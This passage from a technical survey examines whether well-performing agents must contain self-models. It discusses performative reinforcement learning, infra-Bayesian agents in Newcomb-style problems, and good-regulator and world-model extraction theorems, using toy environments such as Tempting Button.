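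### When the world responds to a deployed policy

Two lines of research study this kind of selection in more practical settings. *Performative Prediction* (2020) concerns predictive models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which an engineer fits a model to existing data and deploys it, people respond, and the data change, so the model no longer fits. Retraining on the new data starts the loop again. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to agents whose policy affects the rewards and transitions of their environment. For instance, a recommender system changes who uses it and how they behave.

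Both fields distinguish two goals. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment it creates, so retraining would not change it. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it. The average rewards in Tempting Button show the difference.

| Policy in use | Environment responds to "never push" | Environment responds to "always push" |
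|---|---|---|
| Never push | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always push | 1 | −0.5 |

Retraining compares the two entries within a column. An engineer who starts with "never push" finds that always pushing would earn 1 and switches to it. The environment then responds, and the average falls to −0.5. Retraining again changes nothing, so always pushing is stable as well as ratifiable. But never pushing earns more once the environment has responded to the policy in use, 0.5 rather than −0.5. The other two entries can't last, because in them the environment responds to a policy that isn't in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives another example of a stable policy that earns less than the optimal one.

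Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy directly. Their algorithm nudges the current policy π by a small amount δ in a random direction u, and then by the same amount in the opposite direction. It estimates the reward V of each version in the environment that responds to that version, and computes the slope

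[V(π + δu) − V(π − δu)] / 2δ.

After averaging over many directions, the algorithm moves the policy toward better performance. This extends the search over q from the previous example to policies with many probabilities. The algorithm stores the policy as a list of probabilities and never predicts which action the agent will take. In a simulation, it did better than repeated retraining.

Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets as close as one likes to the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly to the agent's policy and the agent visits every state often enough. They also add a bonus for acting randomly, whose strength λ must outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error requires evaluating at least 16 times as many.

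The condition on λ is very strict in Tempting Button. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as Chen and Huang assume, their formula requires a λ in the hundreds, and with a bonus that large the best policy decides almost at random whether to push. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the example works at λ = 0.5, the value they used in their experiments, even though their theorem doesn't guarantee it. At that value, the best policy pushes about 1.8% of buttons, and an uphill search would find it because the reward has only one peak.

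Much of the other theory is about stability, which doesn't help here. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a learner can always reach a weak, local form of stability by drawing a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, however abruptly the environment responds. Reaching full stability takes further assumptions. But the test for stability compares the mixture with rival policies without counting how the environment would respond to those rivals. In Tempting Button, a mixture that pushes a fraction q of buttons on average falls short of the best rival by 0.5 × (1 − q) per turn, so only a mixture that always pushes passes the test.

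*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) provides some support for the view that an agent must represent itself. According to the paper, performative learning requires "some form of counterfactual extrapolation", because the learner needs to know how the data would change if its parameters did. This is right for a learner that has data from only one policy. A learner that can try other policies can observe the changes instead, though the trials may be expensive, or dangerous if the policy drives a car. Even when the learner has to extrapolate, the knowledge it lacks is how the world would respond to a different policy. It can already look up its own parameters, and a better forecast of its own actions wouldn't provide that knowledge.

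### An agent that compares policies before acting

When the agent knows how its environment responds to each policy, it can compare policies by calculation instead of by trial. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* does this. It repeats four steps:

1. It takes a finite set of candidate policies, such as different probabilities p of taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.
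2. For each candidate, it works out the expected reward under every hypothesis it still entertains, and keeps the lowest.
3. It adopts the candidate whose lowest value is highest, draws an action from it, and hands both the policy and the action to the environment.
4. It updates its hypotheses in the light of what it observes.

In the Newcomb experiment, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts that the agent will take only that box. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect). It forecasts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the average reward in dollars is

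10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

| Chance of taking one box (p) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.55 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |

Taking one box is best when α is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently picked the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. According to the paper, the same approach is optimal in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version, and the coordination game where two players with the same policy choose a or b. Some of these games require the agent to randomise.

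These results show that comparing policies works when the agent knows the rules. They don't show whether it could learn those rules, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn. The results also don't seem to depend on the worst-case rule. An agent that knows its environment exactly has only one hypothesis, so its worst-case reward is the same as its expected reward, and an agent that chose the policy with the highest expected reward would make the same choices.

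The worst-case rule matters in the paper's other experiments, where the rewards don't depend on the policy. In one, the agent chooses between a lever that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better lever also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse possibility instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. The paper compares this agent with greedy Bayesian agents, which do assign a probability. The table gives the median loss relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

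| True chance of a risky world | Bayesian agent's initial estimate | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution helps the agent a great deal when the Bayesian estimate is badly wrong, but hurts its performance somewhat when the world is mostly safe. Neither effect is relevant to self-modelling, because the levers respond only to the agent's actual actions.

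It is harder to say whether the agent models itself in Newcomb's problem than it is for the lookup table or the policy search. The agent works out what would happen if it took one box with probability p, for many values of p, and acts on the answer. It therefore considers its own hypothetical behaviour, which makes it self-reflective in Alexander and colleagues' sense. It also stores the winning value of p and then follows it, so its processing carries information about its policy.

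An explicit self-model, however, is a component that predicts what the agent will do, whereas each candidate p is a proposal for what to do. The winning p accurately predicts the agent's behaviour only because the agent then acts on it. If a fault in the program made the agent take both boxes regardless of p, a self-model trained on its past actions could detect the error. This agent would keep calculating as if it took one box, and it would never detect the error because the Newcomb version doesn't update on what it observes.

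## Do theorems that infer internal models from performance apply here?

Nobody can check every program without a self-model to confirm that it scores badly. Several theorems avoid this kind of search by showing directly that if an agent performs well, its policy must contain a model of the outside world. It remains to be seen whether the same reasoning works when the agent has to model itself.

### The good regulator theorem

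The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which keep an outcome steady while the system around them varies. For a thermostat, the system is the weather, the regulator's actions are heating and cooling, and the outcome is the room's temperature. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a mapping h from the system's events to the regulator's actions.

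The proof is short. Suppose a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible sometimes heats and sometimes cools in the same weather, with different results. Shifting some probability from one result to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible. All the actions the regulator takes in given weather must therefore lead to the same outcome. A simpler regulator can always use just one of those actions in that weather, and its choices make up the mapping h.

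"Model" here means only this mapping. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20 °C whenever the heating is off, a thermostat that is always off is a perfect regulator. Its mapping sends every kind of weather to "off", so it contains no information about the weather. Richens and Everitt (2024) make this objection in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, and add that it takes some imagination to get the usual lesson from the actual theorem. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but considered them unnecessarily complex.

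A deterministic policy is a mapping from histories to actions, so every agent in the formal framework has a "model" in this sense, whatever its score. Entropy is also the wrong measure of success. In Tempting Button with random rooms, an agent that always pushes gets −1 in 75% of rooms and 1 in the rest, and one that never pushes gets the reverse. Both agents' rewards have an entropy of 0.81 bits, so by this measure they are equally good regulators, although the second scores much higher.

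### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different notion of model in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines and call some combinations of their states good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one starting point from which the pair never leaves the good combinations.

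An observer defines the agent's beliefs by picking a set R of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, provided the agent may also forget things.

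The theorem applies to Ignore Rewards if we treat the agent's copy as part of the environment. An agent that always plays *a* never loses a point, because its copy also always plays *a*. An observer can therefore interpret the agent as correctly believing that its copy will play *a*, which is a belief about its own hypothetical behaviour. But this agent needs only one internal state, so the belief never changes and has no effect on what the agent does.

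Virgo and colleagues discuss the same problem using a doorstop, which achieves its goal just by existing. Their theorem allows an observer to attribute a model to the doorstop, but they don't think this attribution should necessarily be taken seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The theorem covers both, so it doesn't establish the necessity claim, which needs a result that distinguishes them.

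### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt require more of the agent. It makes one decision, but it has to choose well in many altered versions of its environment, and it knows which alteration applies. An alteration might set a variable to a particular value with some probability. The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility it achieves.

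They proved that, for almost all decision problems of this type, an agent's optimal decisions across all the alterations determine a causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it can't observe. If its decisions have a small regret, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding alterations at which the agent switches decisions. Tempting Button provides an example if the single decision is whether to always push or never push. Suppose an experimenter puts a button in each room with probability r and otherwise leaves the room as it was. Since 25% of rooms already have a button, the new share is 0.25 + 0.75r. Always pushing becomes the better policy when this share exceeds one half, which happens when r exceeds 1/3. If an agent switches at r = 1/3, we can work backwards to find that 25% of rooms originally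 had a button.

This agent must therefore have information about the rooms, but we still don't know whether it models itself. The theorem takes the utility function as known, and here that function already includes the penalty for being disposed to push. Richens and Everitt also exclude alterations that change the agent's decision, the ones most relevant to self-modelling.

If the decision is instead a single push, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the decision doesn't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expected others could remove this assumption. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. But in Tempting Button, the penalties on bare floor depend on a push that the agent never actually makes.

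### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

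To extract a model, they give the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent must pull it ten times. Its first action commits it to a goal of either at most r openings or more than r.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than 2 |
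| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 4 |

The agent switches between r = 2 and r = 3, which shows that the door opens about three times in ten. Nobody has to watch the door to find this out. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

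For the lever, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect agent at depth 201. The same bound holds at depth 2,001 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one.

The proof uses only a small set of these goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at all of them. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

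The result doesn't hold for agents with only immediate goals. To open the door on the next step, an agent needs to know that the lever is its best option, but it doesn't need to know that the lever works 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

### Weaker assumptions in 2026

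Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the requirement that an agent meet the same standard for every goal. They prove that any imperfect deterministic policy that depends only on the current state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead test an agent on one transition at a time. If the agent does well on a transition, its choices determine that transition's probability to within a known error. They prove that any model of the other transitions built from the agent's behaviour may be wrong.

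*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that randomise and agents that can't see the whole state. This holds even if all states look the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent needs the hidden probabilities to choose between goals. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

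A copy's actions in an extended environment are hidden in a similar way, and the agent's only task is to collect reward. Good performance therefore requires information about those actions only if it would help the agent earn more reward.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to the necessity claim, because it assumes only good average performance. Its tasks are bets like the one on the lever, all weighted equally. Part of the error in the extracted model comes from the limited depth of the bets, and part is proportional to the agent's average regret. For one choice of a constant in the bound, an average regret of 0.02 adds 0.03 to the error. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

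The average in Υext covers far more than these bets. If they had 1% of the total weight, an agent could fail all of them and add only 0.01 to its overall regret. At the other extreme, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers policies that are optimal for a single reward function. These policies don't contain full information about their environment.

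Extracting a model also usually requires telling the agent what its task is. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that the earlier theorems work by changing the stated task or environment and seeing how the policy changes. Υext has no stated task or environment to change, because the agent has to work out from its history which environment it is in.

### Having a model and using it

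Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The extraction procedure works on the policy alone, so it would give the same estimate for the lever whether the same choices came from a planner or a lookup table.

Evidence that an agent uses an internal model has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and altered that representation. Its predictions then changed to fit the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training.

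A similar experiment could test for a self-model. While the agent is on bare floor, researchers would look for activity that represents what it would do at a button. They would then change that activity from "push" to "don't push" and see whether the agent's choices changed to match. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its model comes close to assuming that it has one.

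### Environments that change with the policy

The lever opens the door 30% of the time whatever the agent's goal, so the agent's choices under many different goals can all provide evidence about that one probability. In Tempting Button, however, the chance of losing a point on bare floor depends on the agent's policy. It is 0 for an agent that never pushes and 1 for an agent that always does. Changing the goal may change the policy, and therefore the probability we are trying to measure.

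We could restore a fixed probability by building one policy into the environment. But the theorem compares an agent with the best agent in the same environment, so the performance condition would then test whether that policy is ratifiable. The agent that always pushes would pass, and the one that never pushes would fail even though it earns more.

### When the policy is what has to be modelled

A second problem would remain even if the dynamics were fixed. The world-model theorems show that an agent's policy determines an approximate model of something. If that something is the policy itself, the conclusion holds exactly for every agent, because we can run the agent on any history to see what it does. We therefore learn nothing from it about what good performance requires.

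The conclusion becomes informative if we must draw it from what the agent indicates about itself, without running the agent on the situations in question. Self Recognition, where the agent judges statements about its own hypothetical actions, allows this. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an agent with an average reward of m answers a fraction (1 + m)/2 of the statements correctly, so an average of 0.9 means that 95% of its answers are right. This small theorem is informative because many policies fail the test, though it follows directly from the scoring rule.

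The guarantee becomes very weak when Self Recognition is only one environment among many. Suppose a discounted version, with no unanswerable statements and a best possible total of 1, has a weight of 1/1,024. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy (with early answers counting more) would require the agent's Υext to be within about 0.0001 of the score for perfect play in every environment. Perhaps no agent can get that close, since it must use some turns to find out which environment it is in. Even perfect answers don't prove that the agent has an explicit self-model, because a rule that only counts digits can produce them under one numbering of the statements.

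### The form of the missing theorem

A theorem that supported the necessity claim would need a task class (a weighted set of extended environments), a performance threshold, a resource bound, and a definition of self-model that not every policy satisfies. Under one possible definition, an agent has a self-model if its working memory, while it deals with one situation, carries information about what it would do in others, and changing that information changes its choices accordingly.

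To test the definition, we would need a decoder, a program that reads the agent's memory and predicts its hypothetical actions. The decoder must be too limited to run the agent, or every agent would pass. It must also predict correctly as the agent's disposition varies. Otherwise a decoder that always outputs "don't push" would be right about an agent that never pushes, which is the same problem as with the thermostat that is always off.

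The resource bound also limits how complete a self-model can be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a complete self-model would have to be as big as the agent. The theorem could therefore show only that the agent needs a partial self-model, accurate about the hypothetical actions that most affect its score. Lu and colleagues' method of certifying one transition at a time might be adapted to prove this.

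Meulemans and colleagues designed their agents to predict their own actions, whereas the missing theorem would have to derive self-prediction from a high score.

The task class may be the hardest part to get right. For example, Tempting Button and its reversed version together defeat both fixed habits, always pushing and never pushing. But an agent can do well in both by following a simple rule:

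1. On the first turn, don't push.
2. If the first room was bare and the reward was −1, or it had a button and the reward was 1, push every button from then on.
3. Otherwise, never push.

The agent can always tell from its first reward which version it is in, because the rule fixes what it would have done at a button on that turn. From the second turn on, the agent averages +0.5 in either version. The programmer had to reason about the agent's hypothetical behaviour to write this rule, but the agent only has to follow it. A suitable task class would have to be so varied that no program within the resource bound could hold enough such rules to reach the threshold.
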